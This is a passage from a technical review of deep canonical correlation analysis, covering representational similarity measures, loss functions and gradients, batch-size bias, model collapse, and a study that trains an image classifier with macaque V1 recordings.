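The score reflects the shared features that real encoders can extract with their limited capacity and data. In Andrew and colleagues' speech experiments, it varied widely with the network settings even when the data was the same. In one run, the total test correlation was 38.2 with 50 outputs and 80.4 with 112 outputs and three layers. Going from three layers to eight, with roughly the same number of weights, raised it to 88.6. Dividing by the number of outputs makes the totals easier to compare but doesn't remove the effect of depth.

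*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves a general version of this for a related score, the share of variance in one representation that a mapping from the other can explain. Allowing more mappings never lowers the score, because the larger set still includes the best mapping from the smaller one. In their tests on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks, rotations gave the lowest scores, rotations with rescaling gave higher ones, and unrestricted linear maps gave the highest, without exception.

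However, the proof concerns the best possible mapping, and a mapping fitted to limited data may be far from the best. In *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026), linear mappings from fMRI responses to image features did better than shallow nonlinear networks. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) predicted fMRI responses from the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and found that linear and nonlinear models did about equally well. A larger encoder can therefore raise the score on the training images while leaving the held-out score unchanged or even lowering it.

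Two Deep CCA scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same encoders, number of outputs, ridge term and number of images, and both correlations are computed on held-out images. Even then, the encoder for a wide layer has more weights to adjust than the encoder for a narrow one. Reducing all layers to the same number of principal components first would remove this advantage, but could discard weak features that the brain shares.

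### Reconstruction terms and additional views

One way to discourage look-up tables is to require that the outputs retain information about the input. Wang, Arora and colleagues (2015), in *On Deep Multi-View Representation Learning*, add a decoder to each encoder, which tries to reconstruct the original measurements from the outputs. Their method, deep canonically correlated autoencoders (DCCAE), minimizes

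$$-\,\text{corr}(H_1, H_2) + \lambda \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

where λ sets the importance of reconstruction. They tested it on pairs of digit images. The first view was a rotated digit, and the second was a different image of the same digit covered in noise. A linear classifier using ten outputs of the first encoder made 2.2% errors with DCCAE, 2.9% with Deep CCA and 19.6% with linear CCA, compared with 13.1% on the raw pixels. When Wang and colleagues kept the reconstruction but allowed the outputs to correlate with each other, errors rose to 12.9%, so whitening matters a great deal here.

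This test favours correlation-based methods because the two images share only the identity of the digit. Brain recordings contain much activity unrelated to the image, so reconstruction may do harm there. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos argue that the reconstruction term favours the strongest features of each view, whether or not the other view shares them, and can crowd out a weak common signal.

Deep generalized CCA (DGCCA), which Benton, Khayrallah and colleagues (2017) introduced, handles any number of views. Every view *j* has its own encoder *f*ⱼ and a linear map *U*ⱼ, and training brings all of them close to one shared representation *G*:

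$$\text{minimize} \;\; \sum_j \lVert G - U_j^\top f_j(X_j) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad GG^\top = I$$

The constraint prevents the encoders from setting everything to zero. Benton and colleagues used speech sounds, mouth movements and labels for the sounds as three views, then identified speech sounds in recordings of a different speaker. Their three-view method was 54.2% accurate, compared with 46.1% for Deep CCA and 49.3% for the original sound features. Deep CCA had no access to the labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of adding a third view from the benefit of having labels.

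With recordings from several animals, each animal could be a separate view with its own encoder, and *G* would represent what the animals and the artificial network have in common. Features found in only one animal's recording would have less influence. All the animals would have to see the same images, and the method has the same trivial solutions as Deep CCA.

### How flexible a mapping should be

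Neuroscientists disagree about how much freedom to allow when mapping a model to a brain. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, give the example of two networks that both detect edges at every orientation. One has about the same number of units for each orientation, while the other uses most of its units for one orientation. The networks are equivalent under a mapping that can reweight units, but not under a stricter comparison that can't. The right choice depends on whether the proportions matter to the research question.

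Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks, with 8 to 201 layers, to fMRI responses from the inferior temporal cortex of 24 people who viewed 62 images. They reweighted the features within each layer and then the layers, and tested the result on images and people they had left out of the fitting. Training the networks to recognize objects improved the match by 57%, and reweighting improved it by a further 124%. After both steps, all nine networks matched the brain equally well. Storrs and colleagues suggest that the networks may have contained the right features in the wrong proportions. But reweighting may also have hidden real differences between them, and 62 images may be too few to reveal those differences.

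Evidence suggests that strict measures are better at telling networks apart. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well each measure separated families of vision models that differed in architecture or training. They took the difference between average similarity within families and across families, and divided it by the spread of the similarity scores. The results were 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for soft matching (which pairs up individual units), 2.96 for Procrustes alignment, 2.09 for linear regression, 1.55 for projection-weighted CCA and 1.02 for SVCCA. They left both CCA measures out of their comparison of brain areas because having many voxels and few images inflated the scores. But poor separation is a defect only if the families really represent images differently, and Wu and colleagues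 leave open whether the networks have converged on similar solutions.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose using the differences between brains to decide how flexible the mapping between a model and a brain should be. Two animals of the same species don't have matching neurons either, so the mapping should be just flexible enough to map one animal's responses accurately to another's. They tried this on simulated networks, mice and people. Soft matching was too strict, because it gave low scores even to the same area in two individuals. In the simulations, the best method reversed the units' activation function, applied a linear map and then applied the function again. A seven-layer network was too flexible, because it made different layers look more alike than the best method did, although it still did slightly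 better overall than linear regression. For human fMRI, ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, worked best.

These results conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who used the same fMRI collection and found that soft matching distinguished brain areas better than linear regression. The regression method may explain part of the conflict. Wu and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which often generalizes poorly when there are many voxels and few images, and ridge regression is designed to reduce this problem. The two teams also emphasized different statistics for measuring how well brain areas were separated.

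Comparisons between brains also help to interpret scores raised by a more flexible mapping. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) mapped the final layers of four networks to fMRI responses and tested whether the predictions identified the right image among 515. The best network succeeded 29% of the time with a mapping close to a rotation. Ridge regression, which is more flexible, raised this to 51%, still well below the 82% found between human brains.

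Thobani and colleagues also recommend mapping in both directions, since a model may predict the neurons well and still contain many features that the brain lacks. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) found that neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex predicted the units of artificial networks less well than the units predicted the neurons, while predictions between monkeys were about equally good both ways. Deep CCA doesn't test each direction separately, even though it encodes both views. In the squaring example, its score is 1 even though the neuron's response can't predict the sign of the unit's activation.

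Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of mapping matters less when the networks solve a hard task with few units to spare. Their theorem concerns two networks whose activity in two adjacent layers matches up to a linear map plus a constant. In many networks, units output zero for negative inputs, so each unit's response has a kink. If the individual units didn't match, the kinks would be in different places and a linear map couldn't relate the next layers. The units the task requires must therefore match one to one, apart from their scale. If the task requires at least *m* units in a layer of *d*, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the units match.

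If *m* is 60, this guarantees a match for 60% of the units in a layer of 100, but for only 6% in a layer of 1,000. The SVCCA experiments showed that trained networks often have spare capacity. The theorem also assumes linear maps, so it guarantees nothing about views that match only after passing through Deep CCA's nonlinear encoders.

Another drawback of flexibility in a training loss is that the encoders adapt along with the classifier, so the more correlation they can produce by themselves, the less the classifier has to change. A strict measure would leave all the adjustment to the classifier, but would also push it to match chance features of the recorded sample.

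## Turning the correlation into a trainable loss

The Deep CCA loss is the negative of the sum of the canonical correlations, so lowering the loss raises their sum. Andrew and colleagues introduced it in 2013, and *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) still uses it. Its gradient has a short formula, but the formula depends on covariances, which are estimated badly from small batches. Much of the later work on Deep CCA tries to avoid this problem.

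### One training step

For a batch of *m* stimuli, one step of training goes as follows:

1. Pass both views of the stimuli through their encoders, which gives the output matrices *H*₁ and *H*₂.
2. Subtract the mean from every column, which gives the centred matrices *H̄*₁ and *H̄*₂.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of each view's outputs, with its ridge term, and the cross-covariance between the two views.

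4. Compute the whitened cross-covariance

$$T = \hat\Sigma_{11}^{-1/2}\, \hat\Sigma_{12}\, \hat\Sigma_{22}^{-1/2}$$

5. Find the singular values of *T*, add them up and put a minus sign in front. This is the loss.
6. Backpropagate, which means applying the chain rule backwards from the loss through every layer, and move all the weights a small step downhill.

If one view is a classifier's activations, backpropagation can continue past the encoder into the classifier, changing its weights so that its activations correlate better with the recordings. The recordings are fixed, so only the encoder changes on the brain side.

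### The gradient as a regression residual

Andrew and colleagues derived the gradient by hand, partly because they couldn't find the derivative of one of its ingredients, the trace of a matrix square root, in standard references. If the singular value decomposition of *T* is *UDV*ᵀ, the gradient of the total correlation with respect to the first encoder's outputs is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{corr}}{\partial H_1} = \frac{1}{m-1}\left( 2 \bar H_1 \nabla_{11} + \bar H_2 \nabla_{12}^\top \right)$$

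with

$$\nabla_{12} = \hat\Sigma_{11}^{-1/2}\, U V^\top\, \hat\Sigma_{22}^{-1/2}, \qquad \nabla_{11} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, \hat\Sigma_{11}^{-1/2}\, U D U^\top\, \hat\Sigma_{11}^{-1/2}$$

The gradient for *H*₂ has the same form with the two views exchanged.

The formula becomes much simpler if the outputs are already white and aligned, so that each output of one encoder correlates only with its partner in the other. Without the ridge term, both covariance matrices are then the identity, *U* and *V* are too, and *D* contains the correlations. For one stimulus and one pair of outputs *h*₁ and *h*₂ with correlation ρ, what remains is

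$$\frac{h_2 - \rho\, h_1}{m-1}$$

The best linear prediction of *h*₂ from *h*₁ is ρ*h*₁, so the gradient is proportional to the residual, the part of *h*₂ that *h*₁ does not predict. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the network output for a picture of a dog is 1, so the predicted brain output is 0.6. If the actual brain output is 1.4, the residual is 0.8 and training raises the network output. If it is 0.2, the residual is −0.4 and training lowers the network output, even though both outputs are positive.

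The subtracted term comes from the variance in the denominator of the correlation. Without it, training could improve the objective just by enlarging the outputs. The residual is uncorrelated with *h*₁, so a small step along it leaves the variance of *h*₁ almost unchanged and alters only the pattern across stimuli.

The standard deviation of the residual is √(1 − ρ²), which is 1 when the correlation is 0, 0.8 when it is 0.6, 0.14 when it is 0.99 and 0 when it is 1. The gradient is therefore zero for a perfectly correlated pair and close to its maximum for weakly correlated pairs, including those that correlate only by chance.

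With a ridge term *r*, the gradient isn't quite zero even when the two outputs match perfectly. If they are identical and have variance 1, the remaining gradient is proportional to *r*/(1 + *r*)² times the output, so training keeps enlarging the outputs.

### Inverse square roots and nearly equal singular values

The inverse square roots can make the gradient very large. If an output has a variance of 0.0001, whitening divides it by its standard deviation of 0.01, which multiplies any noise in it by 100. The gradient grows by the same factor, because a tiny change in such an output can change its correlation a lot. A ridge of 0.001 reduces the factor to about 30. Without a ridge, the inverse doesn't exist when the batch has no more stimuli than there are outputs.

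Nearly equal singular values cause a different problem. If two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique, since rotating the pair gives an equally valid decomposition. The derivatives of the individual vectors contain the factor 1/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²), which grows without limit as the two values approach each other, so software that differentiates through the vectors one by one can return enormous or undefined gradients. The same happens if it computes the inverse square roots from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrices, because those derivatives have differences between eigenvalues in the denominator. The eigenvalues are all 1 for white outputs, so these differences shrink as the outputs become whiter, and a difference of 0.000001 multiplies rounding errors by a million.

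The method of calculation causes the problem, since the sum of the singular values doesn't depend on which vectors the software returns. The 2013 formula avoids the problem because it uses the vectors only in the products *UV*ᵀ and *UDU*ᵀ, and rotating a pair with equal singular values leaves both products unchanged.

The slope is still ambiguous in two cases. When a singular value is zero, the sum has a kink, like the absolute value of *x* at 0. If the loss counts only the *k* largest correlations, it also has a kink where the *k*-th and (*k*+1)-th largest are equal. Training usually still works if the algorithm uses any of the possible slopes at an isolated kink.

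### Why small batches give the wrong gradient

A classifier's loss is an average over examples. The gradient on a random batch is noisy but unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches is the gradient for the whole training set.

In the Deep CCA loss, each example's contribution depends on the rest of the batch through the covariances, so the loss is not an average over examples. The extreme case is a batch of two images, where centring makes the two values of any output equal and opposite, so the outputs of the two encoders correlate perfectly, up to a change of sign. Without a ridge, the first canonical correlation is always 1 and the residual is always 0. Averaging over a million such batches still gives a perfect score and no gradient. Larger batches reduce this bias, but even with 50 images, chance correlations between noise outputs are substantial.

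The general reason, according to *Stochastic Optimization for Deep CCA via Nonlinear Orthogonal Iterations* (Wang, Arora and colleagues, 2015), is that inverting matrices and adding up singular values are nonlinear, so the average of *T* over many batches is not the *T* of the whole dataset. The error in *T* shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

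Andrew and colleagues got much better results from computing each gradient on the full training set than on mini-batches. They used L-BFGS, an optimizer that sets its steps using an estimate of the loss's curvature from recent gradients. They also pretrained each layer to reconstruct its input from a noisy copy, and used an activation function based on the cube root. This function's slope falls off more slowly than that of the usual S-shaped functions, which they thought might keep the optimizer from getting stuck on a plateau early in training.

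Full batches need a lot of memory and computation when the dataset is large. Small encoders can process all 956 images in the monkey V1 data at once, but a large classifier has to store the activations of all its layers for every image in the batch.

### Large batches

The simplest remedy is to keep the loss and use batches large enough to estimate the covariances reasonably well. In *Unsupervised Learning of Acoustic Features via Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Wang, Arora and colleagues tried batches of 100 to 1,000 on one speaker from the speech data that Andrew and colleagues had used, with 112 outputs per encoder. With batches of 100 or 200, the total correlation soon levelled off at a low value, but all sizes from 300 upwards worked. The best run reached a total correlation of 80.5 on data held out for choosing settings, compared with 73.7 for L-BFGS, which did well on the training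 data but generalized less well.

The position of the threshold makes sense given how subspaces overlap. In a batch of 200 stimuli, at least 112 + 112 − 199 = 25 of the correlations are exactly 1 before any training, apart from the effect of the ridge, so the encoders can't learn from them. With 300 stimuli, the subspaces no longer have to overlap. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, since chance correlations remain high well above the threshold, but it suggests that the batch should contain at least twice as many stimuli as there are outputs. Reducing the number of outputs would then help as much as enlarging the batch.

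In the same study, informal tests suggested that Deep CCA needed recordings from more speakers than linear CCA did. The best encoders used a deep network for the sound but only a linear map for the mouth movements.

### Running estimates of the covariances

Another remedy is to combine the covariances from recent batches. The weights change only a little from one step to the next, so these covariances are still roughly right, and together they give a better estimate than any single small batch.

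Nonlinear orthogonal iterations, the method in the other paper by Wang and colleagues, relies on the fact that CCA can be written as a regression. For white outputs with variance 1, the mean squared difference between two partners is 2 − 2ρ, so making them similar and making them correlate are the same task. The method alternates between the encoders. It whitens the second encoder's outputs for the current batch, treats them as fixed targets, and moves the first encoder a step towards predicting them:

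$$\text{minimize} \;\; \frac{1}{|b|} \sum_{i \in b} \left\lVert f(x_i) - \Sigma_{gg}^{-1/2}\, g(y_i) \right\rVert^2$$

Here *b* is the batch, *f* and *g* are the encoders, and Σ*gg* is the running covariance of *g*'s outputs. The roles of *f* and *g* are then reversed. After each batch, the running covariance becomes β times its old value plus (1 − β) times the estimate from the new batch, so β sets how long earlier batches influence it.

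The step follows *h*₂ − *h*₁ instead of *h*₂ − ρ*h*₁. This alone would shrink the outputs, because the best prediction of an uncertain target lies closer to the mean, but whitening the outputs before using them as targets restores their scale.

The table gives the total correlation on test data for one speaker and for the left and right halves of handwritten digits:

| Method | Batch size | Speech (maximum 112) | Split digits (maximum 50) |
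|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Full training set | 78.7 | 47.0 |
| Original loss on batches | 100 | 33.0 | 26.1 |
| Original loss on batches | 500 | 86.7 | 47.0 |
| Nonlinear orthogonal iterations | 10 | 83.6 | 45.9 |
| Nonlinear orthogonal iterations | 20 | 86.9 | 46.4 |
| Nonlinear orthogonal iterations | 50 | 87.9 | 46.4 |
| Nonlinear orthogonal iterations | 100 | 89.1 | 46.4 |

With batches of only ten, the method beat the full-batch optimizer on speech and nearly matched it on digits. For linear CCA, it worked even with one example at a time if the memory was long. But the best β differed between batch sizes, and if β was too close to 1, the covariances lagged behind the changing encoders. The gradient is unbiased for each regression but not for the correlation itself, so training is not guaranteed to reach the best solution. Running covariances helped the original loss much less, perhaps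 because its gradient combines the noise from both views through several nonlinear operations.

Chang, Xiang and Hospedales (2017), in *Scalable and Effective Deep CCA via Soft Decorrelation*, dispense with whitening. Their method, Soft CCA, scales every output to unit variance within the batch and keeps a running covariance matrix for each view. It then minimizes

$$\lVert H_1 - H_2 \rVert^2 + \lambda \left( \sum_{i \neq j} |c^{(1)}_{ij}| + \sum_{i \neq j} |c^{(2)}_{ij}| \right)$$

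where the *c*ᵢⱼ are entries of the two running covariance matrices. The first term makes partners agree, and the second discourages outputs of the same encoder from repeating each other. Without matrix inverses or decompositions, the cost grows with the square of the number of outputs instead of its cube.

On split digits, Soft CCA reached a total correlation of 45.5 with 50 outputs, slightly below the 46.4 of an earlier mini-batch method with exact whitening. With 500 outputs it reached 356.8 against the earlier method's 307.4, and with 1,000 it was the only Deep CCA method that Chang and colleagues could run on their hardware. In their comparison, the original Deep CCA reached only 29.5 with 50 outputs, far less than in other papers. They trained on 10,000 digits instead of 50,000 or more, which may explain part of the gap, but the baseline may also have been poorly tuned. With a few dozen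 outputs, decomposing a matrix takes negligible time, so Soft CCA saves little, and its soft penalty adds another setting to choose.

### The Eckhart–Young loss

Running estimates reduce the bias but don't remove it. Chapman and colleagues replaced the loss with one that small batches can estimate without bias. It is named after the Eckhart–Young inequality, a result about the best approximation of a matrix by a simpler one. For two views with outputs *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, it is

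$$\mathcal{L} = -2\, \text{tr}(C) + \lVert V \rVert_F^2$$

with

$$C = \text{Cov}(Z_1, Z_2) + \text{Cov}(Z_2, Z_1), \qquad V = \text{Var}(Z_1) + \text{Var}(Z_2)$$

The trace tr(*C*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *C*, which are the covariances between partners. The second term is the sum of the squared entries of *V*, so it penalizes both large variances and any covariance between outputs of the same encoder.

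With a single output per view, equal variances *v* and correlation ρ, the loss is −4ρ*v* + 4*v*². Its minimum is −ρ², reached when *v* is ρ/2. For a correlation of 0.8, the best variance is 0.4 and the loss is −0.64. With several outputs, the minimum is minus the sum of the squared canonical correlations. The loss requires no matrix inversion, and minimizing it sets the scale of the outputs. Outputs that hardly correlate with their partners shrink towards zero instead of being scaled up to unit variance.

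Squaring also gives more weight to increases in correlations that are already high. An increase from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the sum of squares, and an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03, while the original loss rewards both equally. This may help with noisy recordings, in which many of the weakest correlations are accidental, but it also gives less weight to faint but real signals.

The covariances in the first term are easy to estimate without bias. The second term is harder because it contains squares, and the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. Suppose that the true variance is 2 and that a batch gives 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average estimate is correct, but the average of its square is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 instead of 4. Chapman and colleagues draw two independent batches and multiply their estimates instead. The four equally likely products are 1, 3, 3 and 9,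 and their average is 4. The loss for a pair of batches *Z* and *Z*′ is therefore

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = -2\, \text{tr}\, \hat C[Z] + \langle \hat V[Z], \hat V[Z'] \rangle_F$$

where the angle brackets again stand for the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Any standard optimizer can follow its gradient.

Chapman and colleagues proved that, for linear encoders, every local minimum of the exact loss is a global minimum. For deep encoders that end in a linear layer, they proved that the loss at any local minimum equals minus the sum of squared canonical correlations. These deep encoders may still learn suboptimal features.

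Chapman and colleagues tested the method on split digits with 50 outputs and batches of 20 to 100. The original loss captured much less correlation and broke down when the batch was smaller than the number of outputs. Nonlinear orthogonal iterations captured about as much correlation as the new loss, but learned more slowly and needed an extra setting. The pattern was the same on speech data. They also used a partial least squares version of the loss on an ordinary laptop to relate the volumes of 82 brain regions to 582,565 genetic variants in 33,333 people.

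The Eckart–Young loss solves the problem of small batches, but it does not prevent overfitting to a small dataset. Its batch gradient equals, on average, the gradient over the full training set. If a training set of 956 images contains accidental correlations between the network and the neurons, training will fit them just as it would with the full-batch loss.

Cavallo, Chepuri and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Correlation Neural Networks*, take a more radical approach to sampling error. They argue that the inverses and decompositions in CCA losses amplify this error, so they build the covariances into the architecture instead. Their network multiplies each view by learned polynomials of its covariance matrix, then by polynomials of the cross-covariance between the views. Its only loss is the error on the final task, so there is no correlation term to balance against a task term. On seven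 brain-imaging and motion-sensing tasks, it matched or outperformed the alternatives they tested, including losses that combine Deep CCA with a task loss. However, its final stage takes both views as input, whereas an image classifier trained with brain data has to work from images alone.

### The link to VICReg and Barlow Twins

Self-supervised learning, which trains networks on images without labels, commonly uses losses very similar to these. The two views are then altered copies of one image, for instance with different crops or colours, and usually pass through the same network. Karakasis and Saad count correlation objectives among the foundations of this field. Training only for agreement between the two outputs would not work, because a network with constant outputs would agree perfectly. CCA prevents constant outputs through whitening, and the self-supervised methods use approximate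 substitutes for it.

VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization, uses three penalties:

$$\gamma\, E\lVert Z_1 - Z_2 \rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{2} \left[ \alpha \sum_k \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Var}(Z_{i,k})}\right)_+ + \beta \sum_{k \neq l} \text{Cov}(Z_{i,k}, Z_{i,l})^2 \right]$$

The first term makes the two views agree. The second penalizes any output whose standard deviation falls below 1 (the plus sign means that negative values count as zero), and the third penalizes outputs that repeat each other. The loss resembles Soft CCA, but it uses squares instead of absolute values and sets a lower limit on the variance instead of fixing it.

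Barlow Twins correlates the outputs for one copy with those for the other. It pushes the correlation of each output with its partner towards 1 and all the other correlations towards 0.

Chapman and colleagues made the connection precise for linear networks. The best solutions for VICReg lie in the subspaces that CCA finds, and the lowest possible loss falls as the canonical correlations rise. But VICReg may use fewer dimensions than CCA. Because its penalties are soft, repeating a strongly correlated feature in two outputs can give a lower loss than including a weakly correlated one. Their mixture of proofs and experiments points to the same conclusions for Barlow Twins.

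They also used the Eckhart–Young loss for self-supervised learning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 small photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. A linear classifier on the learned features was 91.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.7% for VICReg and 92.1% for Barlow Twins. On CIFAR-100 it was 67.5% accurate, compared with 68.6% for VICReg and 71.4% for Barlow Twins. The new loss has no weights to balance, and they took the other settings from Barlow Twins without further tuning, so the small deficits on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence against it. The four-point gap to Barlow Twins on CIFAR-100 is harder to dismiss.

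These results don't carry over directly to brain data. Images can be altered in new ways at every training step, which makes it hard for the network to memorize pairs. Brain recordings provide a fixed and much smaller set of pairs, and the two views are so different that they need separate encoders.

### Collapse during long training

A rising correlation doesn't guarantee the outputs are becoming more useful. In *Preventing Model Collapse in Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis by Noise Regularization*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that Deep CCA's outputs often served other tasks well early in training and then got steadily worse, a problem they call model collapse.

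They demonstrated it with artificial objects, each described by 100 random numbers. Each view was a randomly generated network's response to some of these numbers, plus noise. After training on 2,000 objects, they used the encoders' outputs for 2,000 new ones in 50 regression tasks. The table shows the share of variance explained, averaged over tasks and datasets, where a negative value means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean:

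| Passes through the data | Deep CCA, one hidden layer | With noise regularization | Deep CCA, three hidden layers | With noise regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 800 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.98 | 0.31 |
| 1,200 | 0.11 | 0.31 | −1.41 | 0.31 |

He and colleagues blame encoder weights of low rank, meaning that many units in a layer compute nearly the same thing. The loss forces the final outputs to be different from one another but places no such requirement on the weights, because a nonlinear function can turn redundant inputs into independent outputs. For example, suppose that a layer computes the first matrix below before its nonlinearity, which sets negative numbers to zero:

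$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the first matrix differ only in sign, so it has rank 1, while the second has rank 2. In the experiments, the first layer's weights did become more redundant as performance fell. This doesn't show that one caused the other, since ordinary overfitting to the training pairs could produce both.

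Their remedy starts from CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps, which also holds when one such map is applied to both a dataset and random noise. A nonlinear encoder can raise the correlation between data and noise, and in their experiments ordinary Deep CCA encoders increasingly did so. For each view *X*ₖ, He and colleagues therefore generate Gaussian noise *A*ₖ of the same size and penalize any change in correlation:

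$$\zeta_k = \left| \text{corr}\big(f_k(X_k), f_k(A_k)\big) - \text{corr}(X_k, A_k) \right|$$

Training maximizes the correlation between the views minus α times the sum of these penalties. He and colleagues suggest increasing α until performance on validation data no longer declines. They proved that a square weight matrix has full rank exactly when it preserves the correlation with noise. The proof covers only a single linear layer, so it motivates the penalty but does not guarantee its effect in deep encoders that change the number of dimensions. The penalty also requires passing the noise through the encoders and computing more correlations at every training step.

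The gains from noise regularization varied on real data. One dataset paired image features of birds with features of written descriptions and had only 480 training examples. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.81 for Deep CCA at the end of training and 0.92 with noise regularization. Joining the original features without training gave 0.88, which was better than collapsed Deep CCA. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects with 6,400 training examples, the score rose only from 0.60 to 0.63. A larger ridge term did not prevent collapse on the bird data and lowered performance, perhaps because it lets the encoders produce less distinct outputs.

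In the artificial data, noise regularization explained 31% of the variance when the two views shared no underlying numbers and 32% when they shared all of them, so its benefit there can hardly come from finding what the views share. More likely, the penalty keeps the encoders from discarding information about their own inputs, much as the reconstruction term in DCCAE does.

It is unclear how much collapse matters for a brain-data loss, since only the classifier is kept after training and the encoders are discarded. The classification loss also helps the classifier retain useful features. But encoders that overfit can still make the brain-data loss ineffective. Once they push the correlation on the training images close to 1, the regression residuals are close to zero, and the classifier receives almost no gradient from the brain data, even if its own representation has not changed.

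## Attaching the loss to an image classifier

*Improved object recognition using neural networks* (Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2019) had already used the monkey V1 recordings to train an image classifier. The training penalized differences between the classifier's similarity matrix and the brain's, and accuracy rose modestly. Pirlot and colleagues attributed the small gain partly to the similarity matrices. They kept the classifier and most of its settings but replaced the matrices with Deep CCA.

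### Objections to similarity matrices

Their first objection was that the network's similarity matrix uses every unit in a layer, while the brain's uses only about 100 neurons per session. Training therefore forces the whole layer to resemble a tiny sample that covers only part of the visual field. They also objected that cosine similarity can't capture highly nonlinear relationships between the two views or give less weight to noisy neurons, which may mask the useful ones.

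Ordinary CCA would help with the small sample and the noisy neurons, because it finds a separate weight for every unit and every neuron. Only the nonlinear relationships require encoder networks. In a master's thesis on the same experiment, Pirlot gives reduced computation as another reason to use them. At every training step, ordinary CCA would have to invert a covariance matrix with a row and a column for each unit in the layer. The encoders reduce each view to ten outputs, so the matrices are only ten by ten.

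The restricted visual field is probably a bigger problem than the number of neurons, because a random sample of 100 neurons can give a fair estimate of the similarities in a much larger population. Averaging over 20 presentations had also removed much of the noise. Another objection, in Pirlot's thesis, is that similarity matrices compare only two images at a time and may miss connections within larger groups. This objection is weak, because a complete table of dot products between pairs determines the arrangement of all the images, up to a rotation or reflection. Cosine similarity loses only the lengths of the rows.

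### The recordings and their preprocessing

The recordings come from a 2015 study by Coen-Cagli, Kohn and Schwartz, who showed three anaesthetized macaques 956 grey-scale natural images and gratings (striped patterns). Each appeared for about 100 milliseconds, 20 times per session. Some of the 956 showed the same picture at different sizes or orientations. Federer and colleagues had used only the responses to 270 natural images.

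One monkey contributed six of the ten sessions, another three and the third one. According to the thesis, each session included 94 to 106 neurons. Federer and colleagues counted only 392 neurons across all ten sessions, or about 39 per session, perhaps because they used a stricter criterion for including signals.

The preprint and the thesis describe the next step differently. In the preprint, Pirlot and colleagues average each neuron's spike count over the 20 presentations and reduce each session to its top 80 principal components. Each session has about 100 neurons, so this keeps most of the dimensions, including noisy ones.

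In the thesis, Pirlot first cuts the recording to the window from 50 to 100 milliseconds, partly because V1 takes time to respond. After averaging over the 20 presentations, Pirlot treats each neuron at each millisecond as a separate "pseudo-neuron", which gives 4,700 to 5,300 columns per session. Principal component analysis then reduces these to 80. This version preserves the timing of the response, which a spike count discards, but the individual columns are very noisy. A neuron that fires 20 times a second produces on average only 0.4 spikes in a given millisecond across all 20 presentations combined. The principal components can recover some of the signal by combining many columns.

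The two procedures therefore produce different values in the 956-by-800 brain matrix. Taking 80 components from each session was meant to give the sessions equal influence, but the monkeys' influence is still unequal because 480 of the 800 columns come from one animal.

Pirlot also lists weaknesses of the data. The monkeys saw ships and European landmarks that they had probably never encountered, and their responses under anaesthesia may not reflect any understanding of the pictures. This probably matters less in V1, which responds mostly to edges and local patterns, than in later visual areas.

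### Two sets of images through one layer

The classifier was CORnet-Z, a small convolutional network. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *CORnet* as the simplest in a family of networks whose four blocks correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT. The V1 block has 64 filters, each with a 7-by-7 grid of weights for every colour channel. It slides each filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

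Pirlot and colleagues attached the brain loss to this block because the electrodes were in V1. They needed two sets of images because the monkey stimuli have no labels and the monkeys never saw the labelled CIFAR-100 photographs. At each training step, a batch of 128 photographs passes through the whole classifier to produce the classification loss. A batch of 50 monkey stimuli passes through only the V1 block, whose activations enter the first encoder. The recorded responses to the same stimuli enter the second encoder, and CCA compares the two encoders' outputs.

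The classification loss changes every layer of the classifier. The brain loss changes only the two encoders and the V1 block. The later blocks receive no gradient from it and can only adapt to the V1 block's changed output. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image, a change that improves the match in the recorded part of the visual field also affects the rest.

The brain loss can directly change how a filter responds to brightness patterns, but not how it distinguishes colours. A grey-scale image has the same values in its red, green and blue channels, so the brain loss changes the filter's three sets of weights by the same amount.

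Pirlot and colleagues went through the brain data 20 times in each epoch (one pass through CIFAR-100). The 50,000 training photographs make 391 batches of 128, and 20 passes through 956 stimuli make about 380 batches of 50, so there is roughly one brain batch for each classification batch. Over the 100 epochs of training, the encoders saw every stimulus 2,000 times. In He and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, ordinary Deep CCA had collapsed by the 1,200th pass.

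### Settings and the joint loss

Each encoder has three layers of 1,024 units and then a layer with ten outputs. Pirlot chose ten canonical pairs because there were only 956 stimuli, and chose batches of 50 so that each would contain enough information to find the pairs. This batch size is large enough to prevent correlations of exactly 1 between unrelated outputs, but chance correlations are still considerable.

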